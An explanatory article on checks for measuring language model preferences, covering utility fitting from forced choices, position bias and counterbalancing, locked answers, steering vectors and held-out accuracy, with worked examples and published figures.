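# Checks to pass before interpreting measurements of language model preferences

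## What does a preference measurement consist of, and where can it fail?

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. When asked to choose between two films, policies or gifts, such a model often picks the same one nearly every time. Researchers call this regularity a preference, whether or not the model is conscious or has experiences.

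People study these regularities for several reasons. AI safety researchers want to know what a model tends to pursue because it may act on those tendencies when it works with little supervision. Researchers and companies use models in place of survey respondents. People also now ask models questions with no known correct answer, such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost. Alexander and Kling (2026) point out in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that economists have long had the same difficulty with surveys about goods that aren't sold in a market, because there is no price to check the answers against.

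Researchers measure model preferences in two main ways. They ask the model many either-or questions and fit a ranking to its answers, or they alter the model's internal state and interpret the change in its answers as a change in preference. Both methods can produce orderly numbers from something other than a preference.

### From a list of options to a file of answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) sets out the version of the ranking procedure that later work treats as standard. The procedure starts with a list of options, in this case 500 short descriptions of states of the world. They range from the trivial ("You receive a kayak") to an asteroid impact, with sums of money, jobs, government policies and legal rights for AI systems in between. A description can fail to mean what the researcher intends because the question doesn't specify what the world is like beforehand.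 For example, Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that already believes cancer has been cured may attach comparatively little value to the statement that it has been.

The next part is the question, which presents two descriptions labelled A and B and requires a one-letter reply indicating which implied state of the world the model would prefer. This is a forced choice, because the model must pick one of the two options. The question format, its wording and the rule for scoring replies together make up the instrument. A model may choose an option because of its position or label, regardless of its content (position bias), so Mazeika and colleagues presented every pair they used in both orders (counterbalancing).

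A forced choice also gives the model no way to express indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares forced choices with a format that lets the model answer instead that it prefers both options equally or that it depends. Another variant, used in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), attaches a consequence to the answer by making the model carry out whichever task it picks.

The researcher then repeats each question, because a language model samples its words from a probability distribution and its answers can vary. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and collected ten answers in each order, twenty per pair. The share of answers that favour an option estimates the probability that the model chooses it. This estimate is imprecise when there are few answers. Alexander and Kling, who also collected ten answers per question,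 put the standard error of a share near one half at about 0.15. Lowering the temperature to 0 does not solve this, because the model then gives almost the same answer each time and the share no longer distinguishes a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

Five hundred options make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, roughly 7 per cent, which still required about 179,000 answers per model. They began with random pairs and fitted a provisional ranking. They then favoured pairs whose options were ranked close together and had appeared in few comparisons, refitting the ranking after each batch. For testing, they used only random pairs.

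A program has to turn the replies into data before any fitting can start. This is often easy. Of the 16,200 votes Alexander and Kling collected from six models, two could not be read. When a model refuses or hedges more often, dropping those replies leaves a ranking based only on the questions where it made a clear choice. *Mind the Gap* excludes neutral replies to isolate strict priorities and acknowledges that this affects its results.

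### From answers to utilities

The fitting step gives each option a utility, a number chosen so that higher numbers predict more frequent choice. Since real answers contain inconsistencies, researchers use a random utility model, in which each option has one utility plus independent noise. Two such models appear throughout this literature. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that option i wins over option j is

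P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

where u_i and u_j are the two utilities. In the Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, it is

P(i over j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and s_i and s_j measure how noisy each option's utility is. The second formula follows from a simple picture. On each occasion the utility of an option is a fresh draw from a bell curve centred on u_i with spread s_i, and the option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean u_i − u_j and variance s_i² + s_j², and Φ gives the chance that this difference comes out above zero.

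If the utilities of two options differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the higher-utility option wins 73 per cent of the time, and the Thurstone model with both variances set to 1 predicts 76 per cent. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice, so the choice between them rarely matters much. Both formulas use only the difference between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility changes no prediction. A utility of zero therefore does not mark indifference, and it makes no sense to call one option "twice as good" as another because its number is twice as large.

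Fitting finds the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable, and it produces utilities even when the answers reflect no preference. If a model flips a fair coin for each of its twenty answers about a pair of options, the split will be at least as uneven as twelve to eight about half the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to a twelve-eight split gives a utility gap of 0.41. Across 500 options, gaps like this add up to a complete ranking.

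A fit returns usable numbers unless the answers are too one-sided. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show that for some data the estimates do not exist. If one option wins every comparison, for example, a higher utility always fits better, so its estimate increases without limit. Hamilton and colleagues state that this is prevented if, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other at least once. In practice, researchers work around the problem. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, ranked 200 films by the choices of eight models and added small artificial counts to the tally so that unbeaten films kept finite scores. With that sort of adjustment, the software returns a number for every option, whatever the answers were.

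The fitting step can fail by producing a ranking from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this by fitting utilities to a simulated respondent that chose A or B at random. They measured held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on choices not used in the fit, and average confidence, the share of answers that went to the more popular option in a pair. The random respondent's held-out accuracy was 50.3 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, while that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, was 92.0 per cent.

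The figures for confidence were 58.7 and 90.3 per cent. The first is about what a respondent with no preference would score, because the calculation always uses the share of the option chosen more often, and twenty random choices seldom split exactly ten and ten. A reader who took 50 per cent as the mark of indifference would mistake pure noise for a mild preference.

### What the numbers are taken to show

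The last step is interpretation. Mazeika and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 openly available and 5 proprietary models, and their main claim is that preferences become more coherent as models grow. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Held-out accuracy rose with MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.76), and so did average confidence (0.87). Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and yet z over x, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. The utilities of larger models also resembled each other more. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from these results that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense, and they infer particular values from the utilities, including unequal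 exchange rates between human lives.

The coherence is well supported, and newer models show it too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven recent models and four sets of options, and finds a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944, with a minimum of 0.889. Inferring a value system from this coherence requires more evidence. High accuracy and few cycles show that one can order a model's answers on a single scale when the question takes this form, but they don't explain why. A researcher who treats a number from one instrument as a fact about the model in general makes an error in the interpretation step.

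Part of the rise in coherence with scale may come from a decline in position bias. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare in larger models. When a model often answers by position, its choices depend less on the options themselves, which leaves less for a fitted ranking to predict.

### Steering as a second route

The other procedure changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Researchers add a direction, called a steering vector, to these activations and leave the model's weights (the values learned in training) unchanged. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), earlier work used such vectors to control honesty, harmlessness and refusal.

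The steps for steering parallel those for rankings. Researchers first compute a direction, commonly by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of examples and subtracting one average from the other. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this for models that process images. For a preference, the sets might be texts about an option the model usually picks and texts about one it usually rejects. The researchers then scale the resulting vector and add it to the activations at a chosen layer. The length of the added vector is the steering strength, often given as a percentage of the activation's length. Finally, they pose the same forced choices with and without the vector and compare the answers.

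Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple predictors that estimate an option's utility from the model's activations. The probes were more accurate in larger models. But a probe can pick up information that plays no part in producing the output, as *Line of Sight* stresses. Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's choices by adding it to the activations and seeing whether the choices change.

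Each step has its own way of going wrong:

- **Finding the direction.** The contrasting examples may not share one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces most unreliability to training examples whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions, and much less to differences in their size.
- **Adding it.** A vector that works on some inputs may do nothing on others or even push the wrong way, a result of Tan and colleagues from 2024 that *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts.
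- **Measuring the change.** The vector may alter how the model answers, for instance by making it say "A" more often, while its ranking of the options stays as it was.

### Reliability, validity and three claims

Two terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity, help to sort these failures. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

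Jee and Shaw checked the reliability of both individual answers and whole rankings, using pass marks they set before the analysis. They gave each model the same pairs of films ten times at temperature 0, and between 95.9 and 100 per cent of answers matched the majority answer. They also ran the whole study five times per model. The average correlation between rankings from different runs ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 across models.

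Reliability alone is weak evidence that a measurement captures a preference. Alexander and Kling asked models to advise a household on how to vote on a programme to improve water quality, at yearly tax levels from $20 to $3,000. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, recommended a yes vote in all 600 draws of the first round, at every tax level. Yet when they asked the same model for the highest tax worth paying, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, well below the $3,000 it had endorsed, even though the household in that version was richer. The yes votes may reflect the wording or the order of the answer options, which the study did not vary.

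Alexander and Kling divide validity into several kinds. A task has content validity if it poses the question it claims to pose and the model answers that question rather than recalling a published survey. Construct validity requires that answers depend on the factors that ought to matter and no others, and that different formats and scoring methods lead to the same conclusion. Criterion validity is the match between what a model says and what it does when it acts. Economists can sometimes test this by comparing survey answers with real payments, but a model never pays, so testing it in models requires separate experiments.

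How much validity a study needs depends on what it asserts. Three claims about an option X, in rising order of strength, cover most of what researchers say on the subject:

1. The model picks X in this format.
2. The model favours X across formats.
3. X influences what the model does elsewhere.

In Jee and Shaw's film study, all eight models chose critically acclaimed films over commercial hits in 66 to 88 per cent of direct comparisons, which is enough to establish what they pick in such comparisons. For four of the models, Jee and Shaw also asked which film the model liked more or which was closer to its taste, and the rankings still correlated at 0.84 or above. This is some support for a preference that holds across formats, though every version asked for a choice between A and B. When the question became which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings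 dropped to about 0.3, so the original ranking would have been a poor forecast of the models' recommendations.

*Utility Engineering* offers some evidence that fitted utilities predict conduct elsewhere. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These are still verbal answers about preferences, with no task to perform and nothing at stake. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports high held-out accuracy, but its subtitle also reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

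## Is the model choosing an option or a position?

A model that answers "A" may be choosing the option labeled "A", or just the letter or whatever comes first. Researchers can collect the answers they need to tell these apart by counterbalancing, which means presenting the options in both orders. They then usually average the two orders, which removes most of the position bias from a ranking but hides how much there was.

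### One pair in two orders

Suppose a model picks option X over option Y in 90 per cent of its answers when X comes first and in 30 per cent when X comes second. The model usually picks whichever option comes first, since it picks Y 70 per cent of the time when Y is first. The plain average over the two orders is 60 per cent for X, which on its own looks like a mild preference for X.

Log-odds separate the two influences. The log-odds of a share p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50 per cent and has no upper or lower limit. They suit this purpose because a gap between two Bradley-Terry utilities is itself a number of log-odds. A share of 90 per cent corresponds to 2.197 and a share of 30 per cent to −0.847. Let c be the contribution of X's content and b the contribution of first place. Then

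c + b = 2.197 (X first)

c − b = −0.847 (X second)

Half the sum gives c = 0.675, and half the difference gives b = 1.52. Converted back into a share, c is 66 per cent, which estimates how often the model would pick X if position made no difference. The plain average is lower because shares have less room to move near 100 per cent. Adding 1.52 to the log-odds raises X's share from 66 to 90 per cent, while subtracting it lowers the share to 30. Averaging the shares therefore makes a preference look weaker than it is whenever position matters.

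With ten answers in each order, the standard error of c in this example is about 0.63, nearly as large as c. If the model picks X ten times out of ten, the log-odds are infinite and the calculation fails. Researchers can reduce both problems by estimating the position effect from all the pairs together.

### A position term for the whole ranking

The Bradley-Terry model needs only one extra number for this, a position intercept b:

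P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j + a·b)))

Here a is +1 when option i comes first and −1 when it comes second. The intercept b is positive when the model favours the first option and negative when it favours the second. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this statistical model for "judges", language models that pick the better of two responses, and give each judge its own intercept. They collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, presenting each comparison in both orders. *AI Revealed Preferences* also fits a position intercept.

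Some designs make b impossible to estimate. If a study compares films only with books and always shows the film first, a model that prefers films and a model that prefers the first position would give the same answers, however much data the study collected. Cai and colleagues prove that a design must meet two conditions. The comparisons must link all the options, directly or through other options, and no set of utilities may reproduce the order in which the options appeared. The film study fails the second condition because giving every film a higher utility than every book reproduces that order exactly.

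Showing a single pair in both orders is enough in principle to separate position bias from preference, though a precise estimate takes many more comparisons. A design can also work when no pair appears twice. For example, if the pairs are shown as A then B, B then C, and C then A, a model that tends to choose the first option will tend to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Utilities alone can't produce this cycle. Even with a suitable design, the position bias b has no finite estimate if the model always picks the first option, just as an option that is never beaten has no finite utility estimate.

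Fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to order-averaged answers is a different procedure, and Cai and colleagues show that the model is generally misspecified when b is not zero. For example, with five options, each with a utility 0.675 above the next, and b = 1.52, the better option in every neighbouring pair is chosen 60 per cent of the time, averaged over the two orders. Utilities fitted to those averages predict that the top option beats the bottom one 83.5 per cent of the time, but the true average is 87.5 per cent. The ranking stays the same, so averaging is a bigger problem for claims about how much a model prefers something than for claims about which option it prefers.

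Swapping two options usually leaves the letter A in first place, so the intercept b mixes a preference for the letter with a preference for the position. Separating the two requires some questions that print B first. An intercept estimated on one set of questions also may not hold for another. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested five models on two collections of human judgments. When the task was to pick the more useful of two answers, four of the five models were more accurate if the better answer came first. When the task was to pick the more persuasive of two Reddit replies, all five were more accurate if the better reply came second. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, picked the more persuasive reply 30 per cent of the time when it came first and 82 per cent when it came second.

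### A test in one order only

Without counterbalancing, position bias can look like excellent performance. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents a case of this in its own first version. That version tested an evaluator, a small neural network that reads a language model's activations for two replies and predicts which reply a person preferred. The evaluator outputs a score that is positive when it favours the first reply.

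Kirin trained the evaluator with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. Accuracy on 8,552 test pairs was 94.9 per cent, but it fell to 19.2 per cent when the preferred reply came second. In 75.8 per cent of pairs, the evaluator favoured the first reply in both orders.

The remedy is the same split as before, applied to scores. Write s(P, R) for the score with the preferred reply first and s(R, P) for the score with the rejected reply first. Then

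content part = ½ [s(P, R) − s(R, P)]

order part = ½ [s(P, R) + s(R, P)]

The order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. With order removed, the evaluator's accuracy is 64.7 per cent, counting a pair as correct when its content part is positive. The plain average of the two accuracies is 57.1 per cent, which is too low for much the same reason as the 60 per cent in the example of X and Y.

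The first version included a check for order. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs, found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders, and took this as a sign that the evaluator behaved well. But a correlation is unaffected by a constant k added to every score, and such a constant had inflated the accuracy. If each pair scores d + k in one order and −d + k in the other, the correlation is −1 whatever the value of k.

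The preference for the first reply also led Kirin to misinterpret the training results. When the preferred reply came first, accuracy rose from 83.0 per cent after one pass through the training data to 94.9 after two, then fell to 63.0 after five. Kirin had attributed the peak to the learning-rate schedule. But with the effect of order removed, accuracy rose slowly from 63.7 to 65.3 per cent. The peak came from the preference for the first reply, which grew and then disappeared. Randomising the order of replies in training did not prevent this preference, so a researcher can't assume that a balanced training set produces an unbiased model.

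### How counterbalancing makes a locked model look neutral

Counterbalancing keeps an evaluator from mistaking a position bias for a preference, but averaging across the two orders can then make that bias look like indifference. If a model answers B in all twenty draws when X is labeled B, and in all twenty when Y is labeled B, X gets exactly half the choices. A model with no preference would get the same average. A model that picks the same letter whatever the content is position locked.

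Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 18 dilemmas, each of which sets one value against another, such as candour against care or tradition against innovation, with no rule that settles the matter. They put these in Korean to nine models from five companies and collected 40 one-letter answers per dilemma, 20 in each order. To summarise how firmly a model commits, they used an extremity index:

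extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 · |P − 0.5|

where P is the share of answers for one of the two values. The index is 1 if the model always picks the same side of each dilemma and 0 if every dilemma splits evenly. They also counted a dilemma as locked when the majority letter was the same in both orders.

| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
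| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first three models have the most locked dilemmas, but they would look soft or neutral to someone who saw only the extremity column. The correlation between the two columns is −0.986.

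Won and colleagues stress that this correlation is partly mechanical. A locked dilemma has P close to 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index, so a model that locks on 60 per cent of dilemmas can hardly score above 0.4. All the models except DeepSeek score 82 to 100 per cent of the maximum their lock rate allows. The correlation therefore reflects how the index works and would appear in almost any sample of models. The unlocked dilemmas are more informative. On those, Opus 4.8 has an extremity of 0.62 and Sonnet 5 has one of 0.87, both far from neutral.

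Random answers will sometimes give the same majority letter in both orders, so the lock count has to be compared with the count expected by chance. With 20 random answers per order, the probability of a majority for A is 0.412, and it is the same for B. The probability that the two majorities match is therefore 2 × 0.412², or 0.339, which is about 6 dilemmas in 18. Random answering is unlikely to produce Opus 4.8's count of 11 (p ≈ 0.017) and almost certainly wouldn't produce DeepSeek's 18. Won and colleagues treat Sonnet 5's count of 9 as undetermined (p ≈ 0.12).

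Like average confidence, the extremity index has a floor set by chance, which helps in interpreting the lowest scores. A model that answers at random 40 times per dilemma would average about 0.125. DeepSeek scores lower, at 0.06, because its answers are more evenly balanced than random answers would be. This happens because it chooses B 95 per cent of the time and the researcher swaps the options halfway through.

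The model can still have a preference on a locked dilemma. In the terms of the earlier example, the majority letter stays the same whenever the absolute value of b is larger than that of c. The pair with 90 and 30 per cent would count as locked, even though the model leans towards X by 66 to 34 once position is removed. The lock fraction is thus the share of questions on which position affects the answer more than content does.

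Errors in reading the replies can also create an apparent lock. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its 40 replies to a dilemma about pleasure and discipline. The first version of the parser, the program that extracts the answers, counted any A or B it found in those refusals as a choice, which made the dilemma appear locked. The lock disappeared under a stricter rule that accepts only replies beginning with A or B.

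### The same model through a different client

Won and colleagues then tested whether the low scores were due to the models or to how the team had accessed them. They had used Anthropic's models through a subscription command-line client. They repeated the questions through the API, the direct programming interface, and then again with reasoning enabled, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

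| Model | Measure | Client | API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Lock fraction | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has no middle value because it returns an empty reply unless it has room to reason. For Opus 4.8, the number of locked dilemmas fell from eleven to seven to four. At least seven of the dilemmas it had answered by letter stopped being locked, so the original score of 0.34 described the model poorly.

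Reasoning explains less of this than the column headings suggest. It was off for both the client and the API, so the first and larger change in Opus 4.8's extremity must come from something else. Even with reasoning enabled, Opus 4.8 used it on only 127 of 720 questions. One possible cause is the client's system prompt, the standing instructions it sends with every question. When Won and colleagues added a similar generic prompt to the API, Opus 4.8's choice shares shifted by 0.17 on average and its refusals fell from 85 in 720 answers to zero. But the new pattern did not resemble the one from the client, so the exact cause is still unknown.

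Later models still show some locking. In a separate batch with reasoning allowed, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and two earlier Claude models each locked on three or four dilemmas, but when the dilemmas were in English, Opus 5 locked on at most one at every reasoning-effort setting. Raising the effort from the lowest to the highest level increased the share of questions on which it reasoned from zero to 22 per cent but didn't change its lock fraction or its extremity. A researcher therefore has to measure locking each time, because a model's name and settings aren't enough to infer how much it locks.

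### Disagreements that survive

Averaged answers still support one kind of conclusion, that two models favour opposite options. If one model picks fairness in 80 per cent of answers and another in 20 per cent, position lock can't explain the difference, because a locked model would average near 50 per cent. Won and colleagues call this a direction flip. To exclude noise, they counted a flip only when both models were more than 10 percentage points from an even split.

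By this rule, Grok 3 and GPT-5.5 differed in direction on ten of the 18 dilemmas. Such flips accounted for 73 to 88 per cent of the total distance between Grok 3 and five of the other models, but the intervals are wide because there are only 18 dilemmas (38 to 92 per cent for the comparison with Fable 5). Between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, the number of apparent flips fell from seven to two. Differences in degree on the same side, such as 60 against 90 per cent, stay ambiguous because a partial lock could produce them.

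A direction flip shows that two sets of answers disagree, but not necessarily that two models do, because the same model can flip between conditions. Translating the dilemmas into English reversed the direction on two to six of the 18, depending on the model, and moving Opus 4.8 from the client to the API reversed four. These counts include flips close to the 50 per cent line, so they probably overstate the change. Still, a handful of flips between two models is weak evidence that they differ if each model flips as often when the language changes, though ten robust flips are stronger evidence.

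### Scores from work on models as judges

Researchers who use language models to grade other models encountered position bias early and developed scores for it. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses two that apply directly to preference measurement. Repetition stability is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, as in Jee and Shaw's film study. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same option when their order is swapped.

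Together with the lock fraction, the two scores distinguish respondents that look the same when their answers are averaged, which neither score can do alone. The values below assume 20 answers per order, and position consistency compares one answer from each order.

| Respondent | Average share for X | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Lock fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks X | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
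| Always answers A | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 59% | 50% | 34% |

The repetition stability expected by chance depends on the number of repeats. Shi and colleagues asked each question three times, so a model choosing at random between two options would score 0.75 on average. A reported stability of 0.75 may therefore be noise, even if it sounds high.

The 15 judges date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show why one needs to measure both repetition stability and position consistency. On a set of software tasks, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.90 for repetition stability and 0.23 for position consistency. It usually gave the same answer when the same prompt was repeated, but usually changed its pick when the candidates swapped places. The direction of the bias also varied between tasks, with GPT-4 leaning slightly towards the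 second answer on one set and towards the first on another.

### Do order effects express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues accept that their data contain order effects but argue that these are harmless. In an appendix to their revised paper, they propose that a model with no preference between two options answers a forced choice by always picking the same letter. If so, the average of 50 per cent correctly represents the model's indifference.

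The paper gives three pieces of evidence. When neither option in a pair wins clearly, GPT-4o tends to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer B, and each model favours the same letter across all such pairs. Averaging over both orders of the options also improves held-out accuracy for a wide range of models. Finally, GPT-4o always answers A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it takes the money if the sum is raised to $10,000 and the car if it is lowered to $1,000.

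Critics of the paper drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if the order of the options often matters more than the options do, the preferences are weak at best, and the procedure may be measuring something other than preference. One defence is that the Thurstone model can formally treat order effects as another source of noise in each option's utility. But the model assumes that the noise is independent for each option, whereas position raises one option and lowers the other at once, in a direction the researcher knows in advance.

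The first two pieces of evidence don't show whether the model is indifferent or merely biased toward a position. Mazeika and colleagues identified the unclear pairs after averaging over both orders, and any pair with a strong order effect looks unclear after averaging. We should therefore expect order effects among these pairs in either case. Held-out accuracy should also improve in either case, because utilities can't predict the effect of position and removing it should help.

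The car example is better evidence because it shows that content determines the answer once the options differ enough in value. But it leaves a gap between $1,000 and $10,000. A model that is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and that prefers $4,000 to $3,000, should also prefer $4,000 to the car. If it still answers A at $4,000 and at $6,000, it isn't indifferent, because its fixed answer hides differences that it responds to in other comparisons.

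A more general test is to see how order effects change as the utility gap grows, but this fails if order effects are measured in percentage points, because they shrink as the gap grows even when the position effect is constant. For example, with a constant position effect of 1.52, moving an option from second to first place raises its share of choices by 64 percentage points when the utilities are equal, by 22 when they differ by 2.7 and by 3 when they differ by 5.

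If the model falls back on a letter only when it is indifferent, the log-odds intercept b should be large for pairs close in utility and near zero for distant ones. If position affects every answer, b should stay about the same. A researcher can check this by fitting separate intercepts for close, middling and distant pairs. Each pair's utility gap has to be estimated from comparisons that exclude that pair, since the pair's own order effect would otherwise make the gap look small.

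Published results on this point are suggestive at most. Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the two answers differed more in quality. But they measured quality by the judges' own win rates and counted an inconsistent pair of judgments as half a win for each side. Frequent inconsistency therefore makes the measured quality gap small, whatever the actual difference in quality.

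Labruna and colleagues avoided this by changing the difficulty directly. They gave five models 7,609 questions with one right and one wrong answer, first with the passage that contained the answer and then without it. Swapping the answers changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 94 to 85 per cent with the passage and from 66 to 29 per cent without it. The accuracy of the other four models changed by about two points or less with the passage and by between three and fifteen without it. So position matters more when the content gives a model less information, but both readings predict this, and the results are again in percentages. The questions were also factual, so a model may not have known the answer without being indifferent between the options.

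The changes that Won and colleagues produced by switching clients are evidence against treating every lock as indifference. Opus 4.8 would have to be indifferent on eleven dilemmas through one client and on no more than four with different access. Preferences might form while the model reasons, and Won and colleagues decline to call the later answers the model's true values. But this does not easily explain the first step, where reasoning was off throughout. A simpler test is to add a neutral answer, as in *Mind the Gap*, and see whether the model picks it on the locked pairs. Labruna and colleagues recommend a related option, "neither response is valid", for future work.

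Current evidence suggests that some locks are tie-breaks, as in the car example, and others depend on the client. Entering a locked pair into the fit as an even split pulls the two utilities together, which is right if the model is indifferent but wrong if a stronger habit of choosing one letter hid a preference. Researchers who can't tell which they have should fit the utilities with and without the locked pairs and check whether any conclusion changes.

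### What to report

Won and colleagues recommend publishing a lock fraction beside every index of how firmly a model commits, and treating a low index as uninterpretable until the study has excluded locking. They would also have researchers set the tolerance beforehand, because failing to detect a lock in a small sample doesn't show that there is none. For a study that fits utilities, a reader needs the following:

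- **Lock fraction.** Give it with the number of answers per order, the value expected from coin tosses and the rule for ties. Ties matter in small samples: counting them as locked would raise Opus 4.8's 0.22 to 0.28.
- **Position intercept.** Give b in log-odds with its interval, and separately for close and distant pairs. A reader can then compare it with the utility gaps. If b is 1.5 and most gaps are below 1, position decides most of the answers.
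- **Results for each order.** Give the two shares for every pair as well as their average. For the ranking as a whole, split the data into two halves that show each pair in opposite orders, fit each half with its own utilities and report how well the two rankings agree. Assign the orders at random, so that no option is mostly first in one half.
- **Commitment on the unlocked questions.** This describes only the questions where content outweighed position, so it can't replace the overall figure.
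- **Raw replies and access details.** Keep the full text of each answer, count the refusals, and name the client, its version, the reasoning setting, the language and the date.

The order-specific records are also useful in steering experiments, which need swapped answer labels for the same reason.

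## Does the fitted ranking predict choices it has not seen?

Once a study has dealt with position bias, the next check is how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices. Held-out accuracy measures this on answers excluded from the fit. In-sample accuracy, measured on the answers used in the fit, is usually higher because fitting adjusts the utilities to match those answers, including their noise.

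A paper that reports "accuracy" may mean accuracy on the choices used to fit the ranking or on held-out choices. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to choose between pairs of short teaching scenarios. There were 144 scenarios, and the study collected ten answers for each of the 10,296 possible pairs. The paper reports a model accuracy of 92.79 per cent, or 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs. This figure appears to be in-sample, because it covers every pair in the study and the paper describes no held-out set.

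In this case the difference is probably small. Imagine a respondent that picks an arbitrary winner for each pair and then sticks to it. Nobody could predict its choice on a new pair better than chance, yet a ranking fitted to its picks still matches more than half of them. A rough formula for the share is

in-sample accuracy ≈ Φ(√(h / (1 − h)))

where h is the number of options minus one, divided by the number of pairs. With 144 options and 10,296 pairs this gives 55 per cent, five points above chance. With 50 options and 250 pairs it gives 69 per cent. In-sample accuracy misleads most when a study has few pairs for each option.

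The treatment of ties matters more here. A chart in the paper shows 1,018 pairs on which GPT-5.1 split five to five. The other 9,278 pairs had a winner, but the paper counts 9,554 predictions as correct, so at least 276 of those must have been for tied pairs. The utilities predicted the winner in 97.5 per cent of the untied pairs if half the ties counted as correct, and in 92.0 per cent if all of them did.

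### Four ways to hold answers back

The simplest split holds out some of the answers to each pair, for example three out of ten. A table listing the usual winner of each pair would do well on this test even if those winners didn't form a ranking. A high score therefore shows that the answers are stable, but is only weak evidence that they fit on one scale.

Researchers test the scale by holding out every answer to a pair, so they must predict the choice from how the two options fared against others. Supporting a claim that the ranking is coherent requires this kind of prediction.

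Holding out whole options is harder because the fitted ranking assigns no utility to options left out of the fit. The researcher needs a second rule to predict those utilities from the options' descriptions or, as with linear probes, from the model's activations. A poor score may then come from errors in that rule rather than in the ranking.

The last split fits utilities to answers to one wording of the question and predicts the answers to another. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar when they fitted utilities separately for different phrasings, labels and languages and correlated the results. But a correlation ignores scale, so it would stay high even if one wording halved the strength of every preference. Using the utilities from one wording to predict choices under the other would reveal the change.

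Counterbalancing makes it easy to run the wrong split by accident, because a program that assigns prompts at random will often put one order of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. This is a form of leakage, meaning that the training data contains information about the test answers. In the example with 50 options and 250 pairs, the respondent with arbitrary picks would score about 69 per cent instead of 50 if the training set included the reversed version of every test prompt.

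For a position-locked model, splitting a pair between the training and test sets lowers the score instead, to about 31 per cent. The model picks a different option when the order is reversed, so the training prompt predicts the wrong one. Keeping each pair on one side of the split prevents both errors. Rewordings and translations of a pair should stay on the same side too.

The choice of test pairs also changes the score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the option with the higher utility is chosen 88 per cent of the time when the utilities differ by 2 and 55 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.2, so even perfectly estimated utilities would predict single answers only that accurately. Mazeika and colleagues favoured close pairs for fitting but tested on random ones. Testing on close pairs would have lowered their accuracy without any change in the model. With a design like theirs, accuracy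 can even be lower on the pairs used for fitting than on the held-out pairs.

An optional last step in their procedure fills in unasked pairs with the fit's own confident predictions, called "pseudolabels", and then refits. The test set must exclude pseudolabels, because they match the fit's predictions by construction.

### What a score has to beat

Random guessing predicts 50 per cent of choices between two options correctly, but some very simple rules do much better. A fitted ranking is informative only if it predicts better than those rules.

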